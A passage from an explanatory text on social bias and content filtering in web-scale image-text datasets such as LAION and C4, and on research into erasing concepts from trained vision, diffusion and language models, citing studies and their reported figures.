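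*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended this comparison to 14 models of several sizes. It used 597 photographs of consenting, paid participants who stated their own race and gender. All had neutral expressions and wore the same gray T-shirt. The labels were "human being" and the seven demeaning labels used by Agarwal and colleagues.

The effect of more data depended on model size. The table shows the share of men that a smaller model, ViT-B-16, and a larger one, ViT-L-14, each labeled "criminal".

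| | ViT-B-16, 400 million pairs | ViT-B-16, 2 billion pairs | ViT-L-14, 400 million pairs | ViT-L-14, 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 84% | 38% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 63% | 27% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 42% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

Birhane and colleagues emphasize the increase in the larger model, which matters because developers have tended to build larger models. But their other results show where much of the increase came from. These are the percentage-point changes in ViT-L-14's answers when the dataset grew.

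| | "Human being" | "Suspicious person" | "Criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +1 | −65 | +63 |
| Latino men | +6 | −75 | +69 |
| White men | −2 | −52 | +54 |
| Asian men | +50 | −79 | +29 |
| Black women | −15 | −5 | +20 |
| Latina women | −41 | +5 | +36 |
| White women | −56 | +34 | +21 |
| Asian women | +11 | −18 | +7 |

For Black, Latino and white men, the change was mostly from the label "suspicious person" to "criminal", which is arguably worse. The total share of demeaning labels hardly changed for these men, rose sharply for white and Latina women, and fell for Asian men. The test therefore doesn't show that more data makes a large model more demeaning toward everyone, or toward Black men in particular.

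The list of labels also affects these results. "Human being" was the only neutral choice, and few people would caption a portrait that way. Birhane and colleagues warn that someone could easily reverse the results by choosing other labels or replacing "human being" with a synonym. They also could not control the batch size or length of training, so dataset size may not be the only cause. They conclude, more modestly, that they could not avoid harmful biases even with standard settings and very uniform photographs, and this conclusion is well supported.

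Adding languages does not reliably help either. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested multilingual versions of CLIP and found that they matched pictures and text more accurately but also had stronger stereotypes, even in English. Spanish and French increased every kind of stereotype in the study, which attributes this to grammatical gender. An English caption can mention "a nurse" without indicating gender, but a Spanish one normally has to use *enfermero* or *enfermera*.

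*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) is the most recent audit of LAION-5B, the full collection that includes LAION-2B-en. It sampled about a million links from the English and multilingual parts of the version that LAION released in 2024 after withdrawing the original. Fewer than half still led to the original picture, and these pictures contained 79,902 usable faces. One program classified 57 to 61% of the faces as male, and another more than 70%. Both classified 50 to 60% as white, and in both sets of results people aged 20 to 39 were heavily overrepresented. The multilingual part was only slightly more varied in race and age, and had an even larger majority of men.

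They also measured whether certain emotions occurred more often with one gender, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association. Anger was associated with men (0.42) and happiness, less strongly, with women (0.19). Some of this may come from errors by the program that recognized the emotions, which was right only 66.4% of the time on its own test pictures. If it tends to mislabel men's faces as angry, anger would be associated with men even in a balanced dataset.

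Dominguez-Catena and colleagues caution that an imbalance in a dataset doesn't translate simply into a biased model. They cite earlier work on recognizing facial expressions in which the number of pictures of each group had only a modest effect, while associations between a group and an expression had a strong one. The contrastive loss should behave similarly, because the ideal score already accounts for how common each group is. Adding millions of pictures of smiling women to LAION-5B would correct the shortage of women but strengthen the association between women and happiness.

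## What the filters on web-scale datasets remove

Researchers who collect datasets from the whole web, such as LAION-400M, run software that sorts each item as acceptable or unacceptable, and they discard the unacceptable ones. These datasets have no list of categories like ImageNet's, but the filtering amounts to a label scheme with two categories. The filters for LAION-5B reduced about 50 billion pairs of pictures and captions to 5.85 billion.

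The filters on web-scale datasets are mostly lists of forbidden words, classifiers that recognize sexual or violent content, and scores for how well a caption fits its picture. Users of these datasets usually can't see what the filters discarded, whereas an auditor with a copy of ImageNet can open the category "failure" and look at the pictures.

### Word blocklists

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that developers have used to train large language models. Its builders took pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web, and deleted every page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed. Listing too many words does little harm there, because users lose little when a suggestion doesn't appear,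 but in C4 each extra word can delete whole pages.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) and 21% of the text (from 198 billion to 156 billion words and punctuation marks). The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 words, and the remaining ones about 430. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word by chance, which could explain some of this difference. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, at random, a page of 400 words would have a 4% chance of deletion and a page of 1,400 words a 13% chance.

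Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample the researchers read, 22% of the deleted pages with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage. Most of the pages in this sample were the kind the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed much of the ordinary writing about gay people.

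According to a program that estimates a text's dialect from its vocabulary, the blocklist deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. One listed word is a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and the blocklist deletes pages containing it regardless of who wrote them.

C4 would contain little African American English even without the blocklist. The program assigned only 0.07% of the remaining pages to that dialect. If the list deleted 42% of the pages in that dialect, the share beforehand was only about 0.11%. Web pages may contain less of the dialect than the tweets on which the program was trained. An earlier filter may also have removed it by dropping every page to which a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English.

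Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists, partly because people can be hateful without using any listed word. But anyone can read a list of blocked words and dispute an entry, which is harder to do with a list of web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a filter for another text collection, OSCAR, based on a list that schools use to control internet access, with about 3.7 million adult addresses. Few people will check that many entries, and schools have reasons to block sites that don't apply to a language model.

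### Classifiers for sexual and violent pictures

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, a program that generates pictures from text, on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It first used its own classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. OpenAI says it built each classifier by writing a specification of the category and collecting a few hundred images that fit it and a few hundred that did not. People then labeled images that the classifier was likely to get wrong, and OpenAI retrained it on those labels.

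A classifier gives each picture a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a picture is removed. OpenAI set this threshold low to catch nearly all the bad pictures, even though many good ones would be removed too. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of what they removed didn't violate OpenAI's policy. OpenAI reasoned that developers can always train a model on more data later, but find it much harder to remove what it has already learned. This is a strong argument for filtering before training and for accepting some mistaken removals.

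To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content when asked for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. A likely cause is that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the web has more sexualized pictures of women, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

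OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each, and gave each picture $x$ the weight

$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. The filtered dataset is then two thirds cats. The formula gives dogs a weight of $0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5$ and cats a weight of $0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75$. Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

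This classifier has to be fairly weak, because a perfect one would learn exactly which pictures the filter removes and give all the remaining pictures the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI used a linear probe on a small CLIP model so that it would respond to broad categories such as dogs or women. With the new weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

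Reweighting restores the number of women but not the variety of pictures. If the filter removed most photographs of women at the beach, the model trains more heavily on the remaining ones, such as women in offices. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI instead loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women. Narrow filters seem the better solution where the builders can say precisely what they want to exclude.

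### How disagreement becomes a threshold

People disagree about what is offensive, but a filter must either keep or delete each item. Suppose a fifth of the annotators belong to a religious community in which 90% find a picture offensive, and only 10% of the other annotators do. Overall, 26% find it offensive. If three randomly chosen annotators decide by majority vote, they will label the picture "acceptable" 83% of the time. The label doesn't record that most people in one community would have objected.

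The builders could instead train the classifier on every individual judgment. A good classifier would then give the picture a probability of 0.26, which is correct on average but far too low for the religious community and too high for everyone else. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) try to correct this by making the predictions accurate for each group of people who judge by similar values. They derive the groups from clusters of the reasons annotators give, a psychologist's list of ten basic values, or attributes such as age and ethnicity. The model learns a separate list of numbers for each group and adds it to the item's representation, so it can predict 0.9 for one group and 0.1 for another.

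They report better predictions than existing methods on several tasks, including toxicity in conversations and the safety of generated images. An earlier method of theirs, from 2025, predicted how judgments of toxicity would vary with annotators' backgrounds, but it needed many annotations of each text. The new method needs fewer, but someone still has to specify which group's judgment to predict. A picture from the web comes without an annotator, so the builders of a dataset would have to choose the group themselves.

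They would also still need a threshold. Suppose keeping an unacceptable picture does harm $m$ and deleting an acceptable one does harm $d$. If the classifier's probability $p$ is accurate, deleting the picture is the better choice when $p\,m > (1-p)\,d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{d + m}.$$

A threshold of 0.5 means that keeping an unacceptable picture is as bad as deleting an acceptable one, and a threshold of 0.1 means that it is nine times as bad. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the picture above, as the majority would, while a threshold of 0.2 would delete it, as the religious community would. Builders seldom explain their thresholds in these terms. OpenAI relabeled the training pictures for a classifier that checks DALL·E 3's output with the help of a Microsoft program that scores how "racy" a picture is, and chose the threshold after checking 1,024 pictures by hand.

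### Scores for how well a caption fits

The filter that removes the most from picture datasets checks whether the caption matches the picture, not whether the content is offensive. Many captions on the web are useless, such as those that are just file names. LAION-400M, LAION-5B and DataComp therefore used OpenAI's CLIP to score every pair and kept only those with a high enough cosine similarity between picture and caption. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp kept the top 30% of CommonPool, its collection of 12.8 billion pairs.

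The dataset's builders chose the filtering thresholds that produced the best models on standard tests, including accuracy on ImageNet, so ImageNet's label scheme still has some influence on which pictures from the web count as good data. OpenAI had advised against any deployed use of CLIP.

CLIP gives high scores to combinations that were common in its training data, so it should favor similar material. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Who's in and who's out?* on a sample of 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool. About 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. English captions therefore made up about 57% of the filtered data. This is unsurprising, since CLIP learned from English, but it matters for the multilingual part of LAION-5B, which went through the same kind of filter.

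Captions that included words for gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. The filter also favored some stereotypes. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also included a word for men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they also included a word for women. Among pictures in which an Amazon program found exactly one face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterward. Pictures of young women and older men passed more often than pictures of young men and older women.

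Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes more of the groups that were already scarce. Their results for race don't fit the pattern. White faces made up two thirds of the total but passed less often than Black or Latino faces, and Asian faces passed least often. Hong and colleagues also caution that the differences may not come from how CLIP treats the people pictured, because some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions. Stock photo agencies write such captions, and their pictures had by far the highest pass rate.

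CommonPool's builders had also run filters for sexual content before releasing it. Hong and colleagues looked up the websites behind 400,000 pairs and found 4,104 from sites in categories such as pornography or violence. Of these, 211 had sexually explicit captions. The CLIP filter removed all but 11 of the 211, though it wasn't designed to. But if the sample is typical, the full collection has almost 7 million explicit captions, and about 350,000 would remain after both filters. Girrbach and colleagues mention later work that also found sensitive personal information in CommonPool, which neither filter was meant to catch.

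### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

LAION, the nonprofit behind LAION-400M and LAION-5B, publishes links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Soon after LAION-400M came out in 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found in *Multimodal datasets* that harmless searches such as "Asian" or "aunty" returned pornography, including scenes of rape. LAION's filter had used CLIP to flag pictures as sexual, unsure or unlikely to be sexual. The researchers examined about 25,000 picture-caption pairs that had "Desi", "nun" or "Latina" in the caption and a sexual term in the caption or web address. The filter had flagged only 5% of them as sexual and 59% as unlikely to be sexual.

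They acknowledge that their own check was crude. One of their sexual terms was "hot", which a simple text search would also find in "photo" and "hotel", so some of the 25,000 were probably innocent. Flags based only on pictures also miss offensive captions. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, found that some hateful captions remained even after strict filtering by the picture flags. They suggest that lowering the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 may be one reason the larger dataset had more hateful text.

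In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. He searched mainly by comparing digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known abuse images. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers didn't view the material, and a Canadian child protection center confirmed matches where it could. The researchers found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organizations validated 1,008. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that as early as 2021, LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that the dataset contained such images.

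LAION withdrew both datasets immediately. In August 2024 it released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) explains that it compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organizations and removed 2,236 matching links, many of which were probably dead. Human Rights Watch had also reported links to pictures with private information about children, and LAION removed those too.

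LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but this is true only of images that the organizations already knew about. Thiel had also found new images, which outside parties then verified. LAION's fingerprints match only exact copies of a file, so they would miss a resized copy of a known picture unless that copy was also on a list.

LAION therefore used a classifier as well. In the main version, "research", it removed pairs that scored above 0.95 if the text also contained suspicious keywords, because most of the known abuse images scored that high. This removed about 65 million pairs, or nearly 30,000 for every matched link. The classifier would still have missed some abuse images, since LAION reports that 92 samples from Thiel scored below 0.95. In a second version, "research-safe", LAION removed everything above 0.45, or about 176 million pairs, to exclude most sexual content.

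LAION asked anyone with an old copy to compare it with the new index and delete any links missing from the new one. Tens of millions of harmless links are also missing, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links led to images of abuse. This improves on earlier withdrawals, which left users of MS-Celeb-1M and 80 Million Tiny Images to either keep or delete the whole dataset.

The cleanup dealt with illegal images and, in the second version, with most sexual ones. It did little about stereotypes, and the people in the remaining pictures still haven't given their consent. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found large majorities of men and white people in the "research" version. Removing 1% to 3% of the pairs could hardly change those proportions, or the associations between groups and words that carry over into models trained on LAION's data.

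### Models trained before the cleanup

The new release also had no effect on existing models, including version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child safety group Thorn calls this model a "uniquely high risk", partly because its training data included abuse images and partly because the data contained both sexual pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children. According to 404 Media, Thiel's report also says that the abuse images probably influenced the model, but not necessarily drastically, because it could combine the two subjects anyway.

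If so, removing the 2,236 links before training would not have been enough. The developers would also have had to leave out either the sexual pictures of adults or the pictures of children. This is the strongest argument for a broad filter like the one behind "research-safe". Most of the 176 million pairs it removed were probably legal, but an image generator can do without them, and the possible harm from keeping them is severe. The argument doesn't extend to a blocklist that deletes medical pages or articles about same-sex marriage, because the benefit is small and the people it harms are easy to identify.

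Thiel wanted websites to stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion, especially those without safeguards (Fortune, 2023). In August 2024, the company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models nobody was maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An article in the AI Incident Database notes that the model and hundreds of others derived from it were still available on another site, Civitai. Within about a week, a community account had put version 1.5 back on Hugging Face, where its page later showed 2.36 million downloads.

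## Removing a concept from a trained model

Retraining a model the size of Stable Diffusion is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit a trained model instead. Concept erasure changes a model's representation or weights so that nobody can read a chosen concept from the model or get the model to produce it. For language models, the usual term is unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material.

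### Subtracting a direction

The simplest kind of erasure works on the representation $h$. Suppose pictures with some property differ from other pictures along a direction $v$, a list of numbers with length 1. The product $h \cdot v$ measures how far a picture lies in that direction, and a developer can subtract that part:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Because $v \cdot v = 1$, the new representation has $h' \cdot v = 0$ for every picture.

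Here is an invented example with two numbers per picture and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

| Picture | $h$ | $h \cdot v$ | $h'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Failure" 1 | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| "Failure" 2 | (−1.0, 2.0) | 1 | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| "Child" 1 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| "Child" 2 | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Before the subtraction, a linear probe with the weights $v$ sorts all four pictures correctly. Afterward, it gives every picture a score of 0. Other weights don't help much, because each pair of pictures now has the average (0, 0), so any linear score has the same average for both pairs. A new probe trained with the cross-entropy loss ends up with weights of zero and gives each picture a 50% chance of being a "failure".

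The pictures still differ in their distance from (0, 0), which is 2 for the "failure" pictures and 1 for the "child" pictures, so a rule based on distance sorts all four correctly. That rule isn't linear, but a small neural network could learn it. Even a linear cutoff chosen by hand could get three of the four right, though ordinary training would not find it.

### Words that stayed together

Researchers first used this kind of subtraction widely on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that methods such as word2vec compute for words. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he". They then set that position to zero for words such as "nurse" that don't refer to a gender, which removed the bias by their measure.

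In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remained after the subtraction. They took the 500 words that had originally leaned most toward "he" and the 500 that had leaned most toward "she", and had a clustering program divide them into two groups without access to those labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the subtraction. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of 4,000 others, down from 98.3%. Another method, which gathers gender into one number during training so that users can drop it, gave similar results (85.6% for the clusters and 96.5% for the classifier).

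Removing one direction, such as the one from "she" to "he", hardly changes the distances between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that this direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They warn that software for screening résumés could still learn to prefer men from words that are only associated with men.

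The experiment shows that a developer can get a perfect score on a test of one direction while most of the clustering remains. The clusters alone don't prove that the embeddings would harm anyone. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so the words for them should be fairly close even in a language without stereotypes.

### Repeated subtraction and equal averages

If removing one direction isn't enough, a developer can remove more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for this called iterative nullspace projection. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, subtracts the direction it uses, trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

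After 35 rounds of removing directions from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. Clusters of the most biased words no longer matched gender. Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten directions found by their program with ten that people had chosen, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". Removing the program's ten reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the hand-picked ten reduced it only to 80.7%. They conclude that gender is spread over dozens to hundreds of directions, many of which nobody would think of.

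Even so, a small nonlinear network recovered gender 85.0% of the time after all 35 rounds. The words near a profession also reflected its old bias, though the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

The effect on other uses varied. On one standard test, the edited embeddings matched people's judgments of word similarity better than the originals did. But when Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. A measure of the gap between men's and women's chances of a correct prediction also fell by about half, from 0.184 to 0.095.

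Removing a concept may not require many rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) subtracted only the direction between the two groups' averages. This single step kept linear classifiers from recovering the concept about as well as 35 rounds did, and it changed the neighbors of unrelated words less.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the averages matter. No linear probe can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same mean representation:

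$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every class } i,$$

where $Z$ is the class a picture belongs to. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average picture. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, variation around that average can only raise the expected loss. The probe therefore does no better than it would if each picture were replaced by the average picture of its class. When all those averages are the same, the probe can learn only how common each class is. The converse also holds, because if two averages differ, giving the probe a little weight in the direction of the difference lowers its loss.

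There are many ways to make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the mean squared change. Its formula is

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h]).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and vary equally. $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, LEACE removes a single direction. One edit may not be enough in a deep network, because later layers are nonlinear and could turn a leftover difference into one that a linear classifier can detect. So Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE to every layer in turn.

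The guarantee covers only averages and linear probes. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase facial attributes from the representations of four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, then tested whether probes could still detect them. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pictures used to fit the eraser, linear probes scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On pictures of new people, linear probes averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the model, and small nonlinear networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

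### Damage to a related concept

Erasing one concept can also damage another that tends to occur with it. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung. A linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs then fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a nonlinear probe's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

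About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A perfect linear score, equal to 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would therefore average 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal, so no linear score can remain perfect. In the experiment, collapsed lungs treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones.

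He and colleagues propose equalizing the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The linear probe for collapsed lungs then scored 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a program detecting the tube scored 0.767, compared with 0.771 after ordinary LEACE and 0.870 before any erasure. With the new method, one can still infer from a collapsed lung that the patient may have a tube, which LEACE is meant to prevent. They prove that when two concepts are associated, no edit can equalize the averages both overall and within each diagnosis without destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis.

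Erasing "failure" from an image model could cause the same problem. If the pictures labeled "failure" mostly showed worn clothes, a linear classifier trained on the edited representation might get worse at recognizing farmers and builders.

### Image generators

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step $t$ it looks at the unfinished picture $x_t$ and the prompt $c$ and predicts the noise to remove. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, fine-tune the model so that the name of an unwanted concept pushes this prediction the wrong way. The edited model learns to predict

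$$\epsilon(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)],$$

where $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ is the original model's prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon(x_t, c, t)$ is its prediction with the prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. If the prompt "French horn" originally raised one number in the prediction from 5 to 7, the edited model with $\eta = 1$ lowers it to 3.

The method needs only the concept's name, not new pictures. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues change only the parts of the network that read the prompt, which mainly affects pictures whose prompt names the concept. To erase nudity or objects, they change the other parts instead, so that the erasure also works when the prompt doesn't mention the concept.

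Researchers measured success by erasing ten ImageNet categories, one at a time, and running an ImageNet classifier on the generated pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified as the category in the prompt.

| Erased category | Erased category, before | Erased category, after | Other nine, before | Other nine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
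| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 77.4 | 51.5 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 49.4 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 |

The edit removed French horns almost completely but badly distorted other objects. With churches, it sometimes removed the crosses but left the buildings. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, erasing "nudity" reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, an 83% reduction. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

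This way of measuring success requires a classifier that can recognize the concept. That works for French horns, but a classifier for "failure" could only detect whether the pictures still match somebody's stereotype.

Two benchmarks examined the side effects more closely. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that most erasure methods have trouble with concepts that look like the erased one or are related to it in meaning. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that a concept can also survive under narrower descriptions, so a test of whether "car" is gone should include "red car". Models edited to erase a whole set of concepts at once, including couches and teddy bears, still drew objects that looked like the erased ones. Similarly, after ImageNet's cleanup, some pictures from deleted categories remained under other labels.

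Some methods replace the unwanted concept instead of steering away from it. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) gives the example of mapping "weapon" to "tool". This is close to merging two labels and involves the same kind of judgment, because somebody has to choose which concept replaces "weapon".

Gandikota and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that users could not get around their edit even with access to the model's weights. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven versions of erasure methods, including two from Gandikota and colleagues, on ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, all seven seemed to work, and a classifier found the erased concept in fewer than 5% of the pictures. Under harder tests, the concept often returned, and no method did well on every test. Lu and colleagues distinguish methods that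 make a model avoid a concept from those that suppress its knowledge of the concept. The three methods that resisted best under one set of tests also did the most damage, with 52% to 60% accuracy on unrelated concepts, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four.

### Moving unsafe content in CLIP

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text network to read prompts, and many other systems use CLIP to search for or describe pictures. An edit to CLIP can therefore affect all these systems. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP to treat unsafe content as if it were a similar but harmless picture or sentence.

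They assembled 165,000 sets of four items, each with an ordinary photo, its caption, and computer-generated unsafe versions of both. If $T_0$ is CLIP's original text network, $T$ the edited one, $t$ a safe caption and $t^{\star}$ its unsafe version, training aims for

$$T(t^{\star}) \approx T_0(t) \quad \text{and} \quad T(t) \approx T_0(t).$$

The first condition moves each unsafe sentence to where its safe version used to be, and the second keeps safe sentences in place. The same conditions apply to pictures. "Unsafe" covers twenty categories, including hate, nudity, theft, drug use and weapons, so the edit depends on its own label scheme.

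| Test | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text retrieves an unsafe picture (nudity) | 57.1% | 8.4% |
| Unsafe text retrieves an unsafe picture (harm, discrimination and similar subjects) | 47.8% | 16.7% |
| Unsafe picture retrieves an unsafe text (harm, discrimination and similar subjects) | 41.4% | 34.5% |
| Stable Diffusion draws an unsafe picture (prompts like those used for fine-tuning) | 26.2% | 3.6% |
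| Stable Diffusion draws an unsafe picture (prompts written by users) | 35.7% | 22.2% |

The edit helped in every test, but much less with users' own prompts than with prompts like those in its training data. It also helped less with pictures of discrimination than with pictures of nudity, perhaps because discrimination is harder to see.

Poppi and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on ordinary photos. Safe-CLIP picked the right caption 45.3% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the original model, though these photos came from the same collection as the fine-tuning photos. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeR-CLIP* that fine-tuning for safety often causes large losses on other tasks. They attribute this to forcing each unsafe concept toward one fixed safe target, which may be far from the concept's starting point. When they instead moved each concept to the nearest safe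 alternative, accuracy in classifying pictures without further training was up to 8.0% higher than with earlier methods.

A developer could use the same approach to move the word "failure" to where CLIP puts "person". Typing "failure" would then no longer return pictures of people in worn clothes. But CLIP might get worse at finding pictures of an engine failure, and it could still place the pictures of people in worn clothes close together.

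### Unlearning in language models

According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearning succeeds if the edited model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted material. The usual methods are much cheaper than retraining. One of them, called gradient difference, minimizes

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}.$$

Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the material it should forget. The second term trains the model as usual on other material, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that term. Other methods scramble the model's activations when it reads the unwanted material, or train it on wrong answers.

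Researchers usually check the removal by asking the model questions, which it should fail on the removed subject and still answer well on others. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the model may only have learned not to give it. A relearning test measures how much of the knowledge returns after a little further training. If that training uses the removed facts, though, it may simply teach them again.

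Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that nobody can work out from one another. Knowing when other events happened doesn't tell anyone whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They made the language model Llama 3 unlearn a whole set of such facts, retrained it on four fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the rest (157 questions). If the model had lost the remaining facts, retraining on the others should not have helped. They calculated

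$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 72%, for instance, the recovery rate would be 90%. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on dates of historical events, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge. They set the strength of each method so that it reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. In one test, stronger unlearning badly damaged the model's other knowledge, and accuracy on the forgotten facts was still high after retraining.

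Deeb and Roger also tested made-up birthdays of fictional people. A model that had never seen any of these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on some of them after training on the others, so the retraining itself taught it little about the ones it was tested on. When they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the methods but still high for the third. Recently added facts may be easier to remove than facts learned during the original training. A method can therefore seem more effective than it is if researchers test it only on facts they have just taught the model.

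A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts were gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a model might store each fact in a different part of the network, in which case retraining on some facts might not recover the others. A high recovery rate is much stronger evidence, because the model must have kept the facts somewhere.

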